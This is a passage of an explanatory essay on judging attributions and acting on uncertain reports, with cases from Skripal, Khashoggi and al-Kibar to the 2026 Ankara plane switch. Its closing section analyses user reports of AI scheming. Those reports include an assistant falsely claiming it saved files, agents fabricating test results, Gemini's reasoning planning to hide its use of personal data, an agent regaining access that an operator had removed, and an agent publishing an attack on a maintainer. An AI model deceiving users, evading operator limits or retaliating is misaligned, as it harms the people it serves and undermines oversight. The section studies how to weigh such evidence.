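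UNIAN's headline, *London court says Litvinenko 'probably murdered on personal orders of Putin'*, calls Owen's inquiry a court and changes approval to personal orders. Owen had no power to decide criminal or civil liability. In *Carter v. Russia* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the killing. It found beyond reasonable doubt that the two men had killed Litvinenko. It also found a strong case that they were acting as Russia's agents, which Russia had failed to rebut. The judgment strengthened the finding about the state, but the finding about Putin's personal role still rests mainly on Owen's inquiry.

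The British government started with a weaker attribution after somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury in March 2018. Eight days later Theresa May, the prime minister, told Parliament it was "highly likely" that Russia was responsible. She said that either the Russian state had carried out the attack or it had lost control of its nerve agent. "Responsible" covered both, although the second would be negligence rather than attempted murder. Two days later, when Russia had not given the explanation she demanded, May said that the Russian state was culpable. Its refusal was weak evidence, because an innocent government might also have rejected a public ultimatum.

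Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, told a German broadcaster that scientists at Porton Down, the government's defence laboratory, had been "absolutely categorical" that the nerve agent came from Russia. In April the laboratory's chief executive said that it had identified the agent but not where it was made. The government had relied on intelligence to attribute the agent to Russia, so Johnson had credited the scientists with a conclusion they had not reached.

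Twelve days after the attack, Johnson said it was "overwhelmingly likely" that the decision was Putin's. That September, prosecutors charged two men, whom May identified as GRU officers. She said that somebody senior outside the GRU had almost certainly approved the operation. In December 2025, more than seven years after the attack, a public inquiry into the death of Dawn Sturgess, who was poisoned by the same nerve agent months after it, concluded that Putin must have authorised the attack. The inquiry had much more evidence than Johnson did, but "must have" indicates that it inferred Putin's role rather than relying on a witness to the order.

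In the Khashoggi case, the attribution to the country's leader is unusually strong. Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul in October 2018. ODNI's assessment, published in February 2021, argued that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had absolute control of the security services, which made it "highly unlikely" that officials would have carried out such an operation without his authorisation. Members of his protective detail had also taken part. If it is nearly certain that state agents carried out an operation, and the leader has absolute control over them, attributing it to the leader adds little uncertainty.

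But "capture or kill" is weaker than "kill". ODNI said it did not know how far in advance Saudi officials had decided to harm Khashoggi. Suppose there was a 90% chance that the crown prince approved an operation and, if he did, a 60% chance that he approved a killing. The chance that he approved the killing would then be 54%. Many headlines said that he had approved the murder. "Ordered" would be an even stronger claim, since a ruler can approve a plan that somebody else proposed.

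The crown prince denied ordering the killing but accepted responsibility as the country's leader, which is a claim about his office, not his actions. In November 2025 President Trump, sitting beside him in the White House, said the crown prince "knew nothing about it". Trump gave no new evidence, and because he was hosting an ally, he had good reason to say this whether or not it was true.

### Legal tests of control

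Under article 8 of the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), the conduct of private people counts as a state's own if they are in fact acting on its instructions or under its "direction or control". The difficulty is deciding how much control that requires.

The strictest test for attributing an armed group's acts to a state comes from the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, usually called *Nicaragua*. The United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the main force of the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held that even a decisive part in this, and in selecting targets and planning operations, did not by itself make the contras' abuses acts of the United States. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had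 "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred. The United States was still responsible for its own conduct, including its support for the contras.

In 1999 the appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia chose a looser test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. It required only that a state have "overall control" of an organised armed group, meaning that the state helped plan and supervise the group's military operations as well as providing money and equipment. The chamber decided that Yugoslavia had such control over the Bosnian Serb forces.

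The International Court of Justice nevertheless kept to its own test in Bosnia's case over the genocide at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 men in July 1995. According to its *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), the test required proof of instructions or effective control for each operation, not just for the group's activities in general. Yugoslavia had paid some Bosnian Serb officers' salaries, but the court did not find that it had given instructions for the massacre or controlled it.

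According to Antonio Cassese, a judge in *Tadić*, one of the court's reasons was that the tribunal had answered a different question. The tribunal needed to know whether the war was international, which determined the law that applied to Tadić, whereas the court had to decide whether a state had committed genocide. The two cases also concerned different years of the war.

The tests can give different results on the same facts. Suppose the neighbouring government pays and equips a maritime militia and helps to plan its operations, and one crew cuts the cable without a specific order. The cutting is the government's act under the "overall control" test but not under the "effective control" test. Readers of an accurate newspaper report could therefore get opposite ideas of what the government had done, depending on which test the ruling applied.

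A government can still bear some responsibility for acts that a court does not attribute to it. The court held that Yugoslavia had broken its duty to *prevent* the genocide, because it had great influence over the perpetrators, could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk and did nothing. That finding is close to "tolerated" on the scale of responsibility. The court also required "fully conclusive" evidence for the gravest charges, so "not attributable" may simply mean that the proof of state involvement fell short.

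A state can also be fully responsible when its leader is not. Under articles 4 and 7, the acts of a state's own officials count as the state's, even if they exceed their orders. If GRU officers organised the Leipzig attack in their official capacity, it was legally Russia's act whether or not Putin knew about it. "Russia is responsible" and "Putin ordered it" therefore need different evidence, and disproving the second would not disprove the first.

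### What a state does, assesses and can evidence

Dominic Murphy, writing for the King's Centre for the Study of Intelligence, separates three things a government may be telling the public: what it is doing, what it assesses and what it can support with evidence. Each has its own standard. When armed police stopped three suspicious vehicles heading for the air base at Fairford in September 2026, they were responding to a possible threat, and doing so did not assign blame to anyone. A government that says it assesses another state to be responsible is giving an intelligence judgement, usually in terms of probability. When prosecutors bring charges, they are saying they have evidence against named people.

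The closure of Leipzig airport was the first kind of statement, and readers would have been wrong to infer from it that Germany already suspected Russia. May's "highly likely" was the second kind, and the charges six months later were the third.

Stronger proof often supports a narrower claim. A court jailed the men who organised the 2024 fire at the London warehouse storing supplies for Ukraine, so it was sure of what they did. A conviction like that does not establish which official in another country wanted the fire, and a prosecutor may not need to prove it. Using disposable agents makes that official harder to identify, because the people police can catch may not know who was paying them. A reader who hears that a case "has been proved in court" should ask which claims the court ruled on.

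Dobrindt blurred the distinction, at least in Moulson's translation, when he said that police work, the pattern of the attack and intelligence findings together "prove" Russian responsibility. No court had tested the intelligence. His conclusion may be correct, but it is still an assessment, even when a minister announces it.

### Anthropic's attribution to China

Companies now make such attributions too. In November 2025 the AI developer Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. It assessed "with high confidence" that the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group.

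Anthropic could see what the hackers had asked Claude to do, which is excellent evidence about the attacks, but it is less clear how the company could tell who employed them. Anthropic did not explain in its published report why it named China or define "high confidence". "State-sponsored" is also vague, since it could mean anything from some government support to direct orders.

Security researchers objected that Anthropic had released no indicators of compromise (technical traces such as network addresses and malicious files), which would let others check its account or look for the same intruders. Some also doubted that Claude had done as much of the work as Anthropic reported, but a reader could share that doubt and still accept that the hackers were Chinese.

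The demand for evidence is reasonable, because attackers plant false clues. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces imitating North Korean hackers, and US prosecutors later charged GRU officers with the attack. Anthropic also has an interest in the accusation, because it sells AI for cyber defence and has campaigned for tighter limits on chip exports to China. But publishing all the traces could teach the hackers how Anthropic caught them, and a false accusation would hurt its reputation with its government and corporate customers.

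An unexplained "high confidence" is still evidence. Suppose a reader thinks that 40% of espionage campaigns like this one come from groups backed by China. If the reader gives Anthropic's judgement a likelihood ratio of 5, the probability that such a group was behind this campaign rises to 77%. If these groups take specific orders from the government 60% of the time, the chance that Beijing directed the attacks is about 46%. The published traces that critics wanted might provide much stronger evidence that a China-backed group was responsible, but they would probably provide little evidence about whether it was acting on Beijing's orders.

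### Blaming early or waiting

The usual argument for naming a culprit quickly is deterrence. Egloff's *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* quotes a strategy in which the Dutch government expects a state to calculate differently if others hold it publicly accountable than if it can stay anonymous. Early blame also helps allies act together. More than twenty countries expelled Russian officials within weeks of the Salisbury attack, long before prosecutors had charged anyone.

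The evidence that public accusations deter such acts is weak. Moulson mentions about 200 incidents of sabotage and other hostile activity in Europe that Western officials have blamed on Russia since its invasion of Ukraine, and the accusations have not stopped them. There might have been more incidents without the accusations, but nobody can know how many. Sometimes the culprit may even want the blame, because a warning works only if the recipient can guess who sent it. According to ABC News, investigators thought the Leipzig drone was partly a warning to Germany about supporting Ukraine.

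The harm from assigning blame quickly is clearer when the first guess is wrong. Spain's government blamed the Basque group ETA within hours of the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, three days before an election. It kept blaming ETA as evidence mounted against Islamist militants, who turned out to be responsible. Ministers who have publicly accused somebody have a reason to defend the accusation, and investigators who work for them may feel pressure to support it.

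Russia's foreign intelligence service complained in August that German politicians and European media had accused Russia without waiting for even preliminary results. The complaint is self-serving, but waiting for results is good advice. Germany's government waited four weeks and could then cite police findings as well as intelligence. Moscow's spokeswoman said that Berlin had still presented no convincing evidence. Moscow was never likely to accept the accusation, and an accused government's agreement is a poor test of whether an attribution is ready.

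Germany's silence also had a drawback, because for most of August the public had to rely on anonymous American officials, whose vague phrases other outlets then made more definite. Leaks like these let officials blame a country early without anyone having to defend the claim.

It is usually better to start with a weak attribution that the evidence already supports and strengthen it as more evidence arrives. May's first statement on Salisbury roughly did this by leaving open whether Russia had ordered the attack or lost control of its nerve agent. Governments have less excuse for naming a leader in the first week, because that claim is then the most damaging and the least probable. Readers tend to assume the strong version anyway, so officials also need to state what they are *not* alleging. In the Leipzig case, one more sentence would have been enough: "We do not yet know who sent the drone,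 or whether anyone in the Russian government approved it."

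## When to act on a report that may be false

How probable a claim has to be before somebody acts on it depends on the action. The German authorities closed Leipzig airport before they knew who had sent the drone. They were right to, because a closed runway costs some money and annoys travellers, while a bomb beside a plane can kill people. Expelling Russian diplomats that night would have required much more confidence that Russia had sent the drone.

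### The action threshold

An action threshold is the probability above which acting on a report is better than not acting. Call the gain from acting on a true report B and the loss from acting on a false one C, each compared with doing nothing. If the report has a probability p of being true, acting brings an expected gain of p × B and an expected loss of (1 − p) × C. Acting is therefore better when

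p × B > (1 − p) × C

Collecting the p terms gives p × (C + B) > C, so someone should act when p is higher than

**action threshold = C ÷ (C + B)**

Only the ratio of C to B matters, so the two can be in euros, lives or any other unit as long as it is the same one. In the cable case, three possible actions have very different thresholds:

| Action | Loss if the report is false (C) | Gain if it is true (B) | Threshold |
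|---|---|---|---|
| send a patrol boat to follow the suspect ship | €10,000 | €990,000 | 1% |
| move the only repair ship to the threatened cable | one week lost | one week saved | 50% |
| punish the neighbouring government | 9 units | 1 unit | 90% |

The boat costs €10,000 whether or not the ship is dangerous. If the ship would otherwise cut a second cable, the boat prevents €1 million of damage, a net gain of €990,000. For any precaution like this, the threshold is its cost divided by the loss it would prevent.

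The figures for punishment are based on a moral judgement that a wrongful punishment is nine times as bad as a deserved one is good. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that punishing an innocent person is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one escape, the threshold is about 91%.

The port source's report raised the probability of sabotage from 1% to about 11%. If a saboteur would try again, that probability easily justifies the patrol boat, which has an expected gain of about €109,000 and an expected loss of about €9,000. It is far too low to justify moving the repair ship or punishing anyone. Sanctions also make sense only if the neighbouring government was behind the sabotage, while the patrol boat is useful whoever sent the ship. If that government is behind 70% of sabotage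 cases, the probability that this was sabotage on its behalf is only about 8%.

A single weak report can therefore justify protection without justifying blame. It can usually justify further inquiry too, because asking the phone company for the captain's records wastes only a few hours if the report is false. The inquiry should be discreet, though, because a public investigation can ruin an innocent captain, which makes C much larger.

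### What waiting is worth

The formula compares acting now with never acting, but waiting to learn more is often a third option. Waiting is valuable only if the new information could change the decision.

Friedman and Zeckhauser wrote three versions of a briefing that President Obama might have received in April 2011 about the compound in Abbottabad. All three gave a 70% chance that Osama bin Laden lived there, but they differed in what another month of work might reveal. To value the wait, suppose that a successful raid is worth 100 and a raid on the wrong house is worth −150, so the threshold for raiding is 60%. Raiding immediately is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150, or 25.

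| What the analysts might think after a month | Value of waiting, then deciding | Advantage over raiding now |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 70% or 80%, all equally likely | 25 | 0 |
| 80% (a 75% chance), 50% (a 20% chance) or certain he is not there (a 5% chance) | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| still 70% (a 50% chance), certain he is there (a 35% chance) or certain he is not (a 15% chance) | 47.5 | 22.5 |

In the first version, the estimate never falls below the threshold, so the president would do the same thing whatever he learned. In the other two, he might be able to call off a bad raid.

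Waiting is also risky because the people in the compound might leave during the month. If the chance of that were one in three, all the values in the middle column would fall by a third. Waiting would then be a mistake in the first version, make no difference in the second and still be worthwhile in the third.

The answer also depends on the threshold. If the threshold were 90%, as for a punishment, the president should not act at 70%, and the probability could reach 90% only in the third version. The threshold for a precaution with little downside is so low that further study will rarely change the decision, so there is little point in waiting.

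### Whether numbers make officials reckless

Comparing "likely" with a threshold of 60% requires turning the word into a number. Some officials fear that a precise-looking figure will make decision makers too willing to act. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested whether this happens with 407 national security officials, most of them US military officers, and with members of the public.

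In the main experiment, 208 officials at the National War College read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to aid local forces against insurgents. Half saw probabilities in words and half saw the equivalent percentages. In the middle version of the hostage story, the hostages were either "likely" or 65% likely to be at the suspected location. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information. A second group of 199 officials, at Air University, saw only the middle version of the hostage story.

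Numbers did not increase average support for action. In the second group, average support for the rescue fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Across all the stories, numbers reduced support for action by 0.45 points among 1,458 members of the public, but by only 0.10 among the War College officials, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

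The War College officials did react strongly to the version of the hostage story that the second group also saw: numbers reduced their support by 0.92 points. One such result among nine combinations of story and version could be a fluke, but that is less likely because the second group's support fell by nearly the same amount. The experiment is good evidence against the fear that numbers make officials reckless. It is also good evidence that numbers make them more cautious about the hostage rescue, but weak evidence that they do so for the other two decisions.

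This may be partly because people read "likely" as meaning more than 65%. It can't be the only reason, because the public's support for the rescue also fell when "even chance" became "50 percent", and few people misread "even chance".

Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that more caution is not always better. If a rescue is justified at a probability of 40%, an official who hesitates at 65% is making a mistake. The numbers may also be wrong. In a second experiment, participants who had to estimate probabilities in numbers were more overconfident than those who chose from a list of words, especially if they were poor forecasters. But Friedman's later study found that officials who used words were badly overconfident too. So it makes sense to give decision makers numbers, but also to train the people who produce them.

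### Al-Kibar, 2007

In spring 2007, US intelligence obtained photographs taken inside a plain building at al-Kibar, in the Syrian desert. They showed a nuclear reactor under construction that resembled one at Yongbyon in North Korea. President George W. Bush had to decide whether to bomb the Syrian reactor.

Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Bush's Decision on Al Kibar* (2011) quotes journalist Bob Woodward's account of what CIA director Michael Hayden told Bush. Hayden had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear work for ten years, medium confidence that North Korea had built this reactor, and low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme.

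The low confidence concerned only the weapons programme. A reactor of this type produces plutonium in its fuel, and a separate reprocessing plant must extract the plutonium before it can be used in a bomb. The CIA had not found such a plant, or a factory to make the fuel. But the reactor had no power lines and was poorly suited to research, so analysts could think of no purpose for it except weapons. In *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria’s Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), an official told reporters that the agencies believed the reactor was for weapons despite the limited evidence.

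Bush decided not to strike. According to Ynetnews, he wrote in his memoir that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his agencies would "stand up and say it's a weapons program". He also feared severe "blowback" from bombing a country without warning. Hayden recalls Bush saying that his policy of pre-emption required an imminent threat, and that low confidence in a weapons programme made it very hard to justify an attack.

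The label may also have been meant to influence policy. Woodward reports that Hayden later told others he had shaped the presentation to discourage a strike, because the intelligence was weak. That is a questionable use of a confidence level, because a president can't properly apply his own threshold for acting if his adviser has already adjusted the evidence to suit a preferred decision.

Jeffrey Lewis, the founder of Arms Control Wonk, could not understand why the failure to find the other facilities reassured anyone, since they might have been well hidden. The arithmetic supports him. Suppose analysts thought there was a 90% chance that the reactor was for weapons, and that if it was, they had a 30% chance of finding a reprocessing plant by mid-2007. Not finding one would lower the probability that the reactor was for weapons only to about 86%. The failure was even weaker evidence if Syria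 had not yet built the plant, because there was nothing to find.

Friedman and Zeckhauser defend the decision on different grounds. Analysts believed that the reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon, they could keep studying it, and the problem might resolve itself without American action. Those are good reasons to wait, but they don't account for how soon the reactor could start running. The officials at the 2008 briefing said it could have started up at any time from August 2007, though it probably needed weeks or months of testing. Lewis thought that if there was a time to strike, it was before the reactor was running. If so, the best opportunity to prevent a bomb would have lasted only months.

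Israel went ahead and destroyed the building on 6 September 2007. The two governments could have reached different decisions even if they agreed on the facts. Israel considered a Syrian nuclear capability a threat to its existence, so it stood to gain much more from a successful strike and therefore had a lower threshold for acting.

Confirmation took another nineteen years. Syria cleared the site and obstructed inspectors, and in 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could say only that the building was "very likely" a reactor, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Finds Uranium Traces in Syria Linked to Site Bombed by Israel*. Syria's new government later let inspectors excavate. Davenport (2026) reports in *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* that the agency's head said in August 2026 that this work supported the long-standing view that Syria had been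 secretly building the reactor.

Some of the missing evidence has also been found. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) describes a confidential IAEA report that lists a fuel fabrication plant, a location connected with "planned reprocessing activities" and about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal in fuel rods. These findings considerably strengthen the weapons judgement, though the article mentions no evidence of work on a bomb itself.

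Bush could not have known about the findings in 2007, so they do not show that he chose badly. Holding off was reasonable if he thought that a strike might start a war and that diplomacy still had a few months to work. The missing facilities were a poor reason to hold off, and anyone who insisted on finding them before acting would have waited until after the Assad government fell.

### Abbottabad, 2011

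Obama ordered an attack on weaker evidence than Bush had. Estimates of the chance that the intelligence was correct ranged from about 40% to 95%, and Obama treated the odds as roughly even.

A disagreement like this matters only if the threshold for acting lies within the range of estimates. If Obama thought catching bin Laden would be twice as good as a mistaken raid would be bad, his threshold was 33%, and even the most sceptical adviser's figure was enough. If he thought a mistaken raid would be twice as bad as a successful one would be good, his threshold was 67%, and he needed to work out who was right. He ordered the raid at what he considered even odds, so if he was being consistent, his threshold was at or below 50%. He could have avoided some of the argument over percentages by first asking his advisers how bad a mistaken raid would be.

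The evidence about who lived in the compound was still thin in spring 2011. The main change since autumn 2010 was that there was no longer much to gain by waiting for more. When officials first told Obama about the compound, he asked them to find other ways to identify the occupants. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, some of these produced useful information but none identified the occupants, and by spring the agencies had run out of practical options. Meanwhile, every extra week increased the risk that the occupants would notice the surveillance or move for some other reason.

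Bin Laden was there, and most Americans thought Obama had made the right decision. But the result doesn't prove that, because if the odds really were even, an equally good decision would have led to a raid on someone else's house half the time.

### The aircraft switch in Ankara, 2026

On 8 July 2026, as President Trump was about to leave a NATO summit in Turkey, Israel passed on a warning that Iran might attack Air Force One with a shoulder-fired missile. Trump boarded the plane in public, left it secretly in a catering truck and flew to Britain on another military aircraft. The Washington Post revealed the switch a month later.

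The Post's follow-up, *CIA had ‘low confidence’ in Iranian threat before Trump switched planes* (2026), carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, cites unnamed officials who said CIA analysts did not find the intelligence compelling. One called it "Israeli-derived, not U.S.-generated, and viewed as low confidence". ABC News' *US intel officials assessed threat to Trump was not credible* (2026) reports that Israel had not had time to vet the information properly but shared it because Trump was about to leave. The CIA declined to comment, so the public knows its view only second-hand.

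In the al-Kibar case, the label "low confidence" accompanied near certainty. In the Ankara case, however, ABC's sources said the US ultimately saw no serious or immediate threat, which suggests that officials doubted the claim itself.

The Secret Service could accept all of that and still move the president. Suppose that his death would be 10,000 times as bad as the trouble of changing planes, and that changing planes would prevent it. The move is then worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 0.01%. An analyst who put the chance at 0.1% would call an attack very improbable, but that is still ten times the threshold. An official told the Post that the Secret Service had already had "three near misses with this president" and was not taking chances.

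After Trump had left, US and Turkish investigators found no evidence of an operational plot, according to one of ABC's sources. That makes the plot less likely, but it does not make the switch a mistake, because a precaution worth taking even when the threat has only a 0.01% chance of being real will turn out to be unnecessary nearly every time.

Better objections concern how the Secret Service carried out the switch. According to the Post's first report (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), journalists and some White House staff did not know about it. The plan protected the president but left other people on the plane that Iran was supposedly going to attack. If a one-in-a-thousand risk was enough to move him, it was arguably enough to warn them, unless a warning would have given the secret away. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, reportedly knew about both the threat and the plan and boarded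 the old plane anyway. He may have thought the danger was tiny, but he may also have wanted the decoy to look convincing.

The Secret Service also has its own reason to set a low threshold, because it would take most of the blame if somebody killed the president and hardly any for inconveniencing reporters. An agency in that position will tend to count C as smaller than it is for everyone else.

| | Al-Kibar | Abbottabad | Ankara |
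|---|---|---|---|
| Claim behind the action | the reactor was for weapons | bin Laden was in the compound | Iran was about to attack the plane |
| Probability | almost certain, on limited evidence | about 40% to 95% | apparently low |
| Cost of a mistake | an unjustified attack, perhaps a war | deaths and a crisis with Pakistan | disruption and deception |
| Value of waiting | some, for a few months | little left | almost none before take-off |
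| Decision | no strike | raid | switch planes |

The government was more willing to act on less probable claims, which looks reasonable given the other rows of the table.

### Whether harming people takes more than a high probability

Suppose 95 of the 100 sailors on a ship join a mutiny and nobody can tell which five stayed out. The probability that each sailor is guilty is 95%, above the 90% threshold for punishment. Yet most people would think it wrong to jail a sailor on that basis. Critics of the formula conclude that harming someone requires reliable evidence about that person as well as a high probability of guilt.

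A defender of the formula can answer that it gives the wrong result only because C is too low. If courts jailed people on statistics like these, staying out of a mutiny would no longer keep a sailor out of prison. Counting that harm raises the threshold. Waiting is also valuable because a court could question the crew. And people who claim to be 95% sure are often wrong much more than 5% of the time. Demanding evidence about the particular case protects against a mistaken prior, like the one that misled the analysts who believed Curveball.

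These replies explain much of the intuition, but perhaps not all of it. Many people would still refuse to jail the sailor even if there were nothing more to learn and the 95% figure were exactly right. They think he has a right not to suffer for what the others did.

The simplest solution is to treat reliable evidence as a separate condition for punishments and attacks. Bush's reasoning about al-Kibar fits that rule, although he had very good evidence about the reactor itself and lacked it only about the reactor's purpose. The condition should not apply to precautions that harm nobody. The patrol boat does not violate the captain's rights by following his ship, and demanding strong evidence before sending the boat would only leave the cable unprotected.

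### The one percent doctrine

The journalist Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) takes its name from a remark by Vice President Dick Cheney in November 2001. Cheney had heard that Pakistani scientists might be helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon. He said that if there was even a 1% chance of this, the United States had to respond as if it were certain.

The objection is that the action threshold leads to the same result. If B is large enough, C ÷ (C + B) is close to zero, so almost any rumour about a nuclear bomb seems to justify almost any response.

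But the formula does not justify treating a 1% chance as a certainty. Suppose a nuclear attack would kill a million people, and a war that killed 100,000 would prevent it. If only the number of deaths mattered, the war would be worth fighting if the attack were certain. At 1%, the expected loss is 10,000 deaths, so the war would kill ten times as many people as it could be expected to save. The chance of an attack would have to be more than 10% to justify the war, or more than 20% if the war had only an even chance of preventing it. A 1% chance would justify searching ships, guarding nuclear material and questioning the scientists.

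The war could also make a nuclear attack more likely, for example by convincing other governments that they need nuclear weapons. Cheney's rule would then require treating that risk as a certainty too, and it gives no way to choose which of the two risks to act on.

The objection is partly right. When the possible loss is enormous, the right decision can depend on whether a probability is 1% or 0.01%, and analysts probably can't tell which it is. Official language makes this worse. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that "remote" could describe a chance of one in ten, one in a hundred or one in a million. Someone who wants an expensive response to a remote danger should at least have to say which of these they mean, and why the chance isn't a hundred times smaller.

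### Planted reports

If other people know that a government will act on very weak warnings, they can make it act by inventing one. Some US officials suspected something like this in Ankara. A current and a former official told the Post that some in US intelligence thought Israel had shared the warning less to inform Trump than to influence his decisions and US policy in the region. The current official said Israel was worried about Trump's friendly relations with Turkey's president. This suspicion is also anonymous, and Israel would have had good reason to warn of a real threat.

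Planted reports make genuine ones less credible. Suppose one in 1,000 presidential flights faces a real plot, half of real plots lead to a warning, and honest mistakes lead to a false warning before one in 1,000 of the other flights. A warning then means about a 33% chance of a plot. If somebody starts planting warnings before 5% of flights, that chance falls to about 1%.

That is still a hundred times the 0.01% threshold, so the Secret Service should keep switching planes. This lets the person planting the warnings trigger a switch whenever they like, and they might use one to move the president onto a plane that is easier to attack. Ignoring weak warnings would stop this, but the Secret Service would then ignore the real ones too.

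A better defence is to make the response useless to whoever planted the warning. The Secret Service could vary the president's aircraft at random, so that a warning changed little and nobody could predict which plane he would take. It could also record which sources send false alarms. Above all, the government can keep requiring stronger evidence to change policy than to protect the president. A planted warning might then cause an evening's inconvenience, but it would not lead to sanctions on Iran or a quarrel with Turkey.

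Keeping them separate is hard. A president who has just escaped in a catering truck may feel more hostile to Iran whatever the CIA thinks of the evidence, and the public may assume that such an elaborate escape means the plot was real. Officials who take a precaution on weak evidence should therefore tell the president at the time how weak it is, and also tell the public if the precaution becomes known.

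## Users' reports of AI misbehaviour

Users of AI systems also report hidden wrongdoing, usually by posting a screenshot on social media. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collected hundreds of these posts for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. In one post, a coding assistant told its user that it had saved some files to disk, when it had only kept them in its working memory. The user asked twice whether it had really saved them, and it said it had. The program later cleared that memory, and the data disappeared.

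One reader will call this a mistake, another a lie, and a third will say that the AI was scheming.

### Five claims in "the AI schemed"

To say that an AI system schemed is to make at least five claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | In the case of the lost files | What else could explain the post |
|---|---|---|
| the event happened | the files were never on the disk | the user faked or misread the screenshot |
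| the system did it | the assistant failed to save them | the user deleted them by accident |
| nobody told it to | no instruction asked it to skip the step or pretend | a joke or test that the user left out |
| it hid the act | it had information that the files were not there and said they were | it mistook its own memory for the disk |
| it was pursuing a goal | the false answer served some end, such as finishing sooner | it gave the usual answer to that question |

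Suppose a reader gives the event a 95% chance, and gives each of the next two claims a 95% chance if the claims before it are true. The chance that the assistant did it unprompted is then 86%. If the reader thinks there is a 40% chance that it then hid the act, and a 50% chance that it was pursuing a goal if it did, the chance of scheming is 17%. Someone can believe almost everything in a post and still reasonably think that "scheming" is probably the wrong word.

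Readers tend to assume concealment too quickly. AI systems often make false statements without hiding anything, so a false answer alone does not show concealment. An assistant that wrongly tells a user a save succeeded is concealing the failure only if it had already received some sign of it, such as an error message.

Evidence of a goal comes mainly from how a system responds to obstacles. If it fails once and stops, a simple error explains that well. In another of the collected cases, an agent (an AI system that acts through software, for example by running programs or sending email) found another way to keep posting on a chat service after an operator took away its access. That looks more like pursuing a goal, though the goal may have been only the task somebody had given it.

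### Screenshots, shared links and logs

Screenshots are easy to fake and even easier to crop. A screenshot may leave out an earlier message in which the user told the system to play a villain. But when an agent is working on a user's own computer, a screenshot may be the only evidence the user can post.

Some chatbots let users publish a conversation as a link to a page on the company's own site. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that nobody can doctor these pages, which makes them very good evidence that the system produced those words. The pages also show what the user typed, but may not show standing instructions set elsewhere. They are much weaker evidence of what the system did, because a chatbot with no access to a user's files can still write "I have deleted your files".

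A full log records the instructions, actions and results in order. For the lost files, it could show whether the assistant tried to save them and whether it received an error message before saying it had saved them. A full log is the most direct evidence of whether the assistant concealed something. The user could edit a log too, so a copy held by someone else is more trustworthy.

AI conduct is also easier to investigate than human conduct in one respect, because other people can often reproduce it. If ten strangers give the same system the same task and several get the same false answer, the original report is unlikely to have been faked. A failure to reproduce the behaviour is weaker evidence, because these systems vary from one run to the next and companies change them often.

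### Why a confession is weak evidence

Users who catch an AI system misbehaving often ask it to explain itself, and its reply is often a confession. One coding agent repeatedly claimed to have fixed a fault and made up data to support the claim. It then wrote to its user that it had done this "so you'd stop being angry". Another system wrote that it had invented the results of trading tests "to sound authoritative". Posts like these spread well because they seem to reveal the system's motive.

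An assistant's confession, quoted in a user's report, is weak evidence of what it did or why. A language model writes replies that fit the conversation so far, and after a user accuses it of lying, an apology that gives a motive for lying fits well. Developers also train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward agreeing with the user. And the model may have no record of what produced its earlier answer, in which case it can only reread the conversation and suggest a reason, as any other reader could.

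Suppose a system would confess to misleading the user on purpose in 90% of the cases where it had done so, and in 70% of the cases where it had made an honest error. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so a confession raises the 17% chance of scheming to 21%. A user can test whether the system's confessions are informative by accusing it of something it did not do. If it confesses to that as well, its first confession is almost no evidence of scheming. Denials are no better as evidence, for the same reasons.

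An AI system's confession is more useful when the user can check it. If the system says it never ran the tests, the log will show whether it did, and the log, rather than the confession, is then the evidence. Nobody can check a stated motive, such as "to sound authoritative", against a log.

Some systems also display written reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. In one post, Google's Gemini mentioned that the user had worked with a particular software tool. When the user asked how it knew, its displayed reasoning contained a plan to hide that the information came from stored personal data, and Gemini answered that it had only made an inference. This plan is stronger evidence than a confession, because Gemini wrote it before giving the misleading answer and nobody had suggested the motive to it. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues warn that a chain of thought does not always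 reflect what produced the answer, and advise extra caution with cases that rest mainly on one.

### The matplotlib case

The best-documented user report so far concerns matplotlib, a free charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun, which also used the name MJ Rathbun, proposed a small change to its code. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project requires a human to be involved in every new contribution and he had set this task aside for beginners. The account then published a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice.

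On 12 February the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the code was clearly AI-generated and that the account seemed to be running on OpenClaw, free software that lets an AI model act through its own accounts. Nobody knew who had set it up. Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, considered two explanations. A person might have told the agent to write the post or to retaliate against anyone who crossed it, or the agent might have written the post unprompted, starting from harmless instructions. The second explanation was plausible because OpenClaw gives each agent a file describing its personality that the agent can rewrite.

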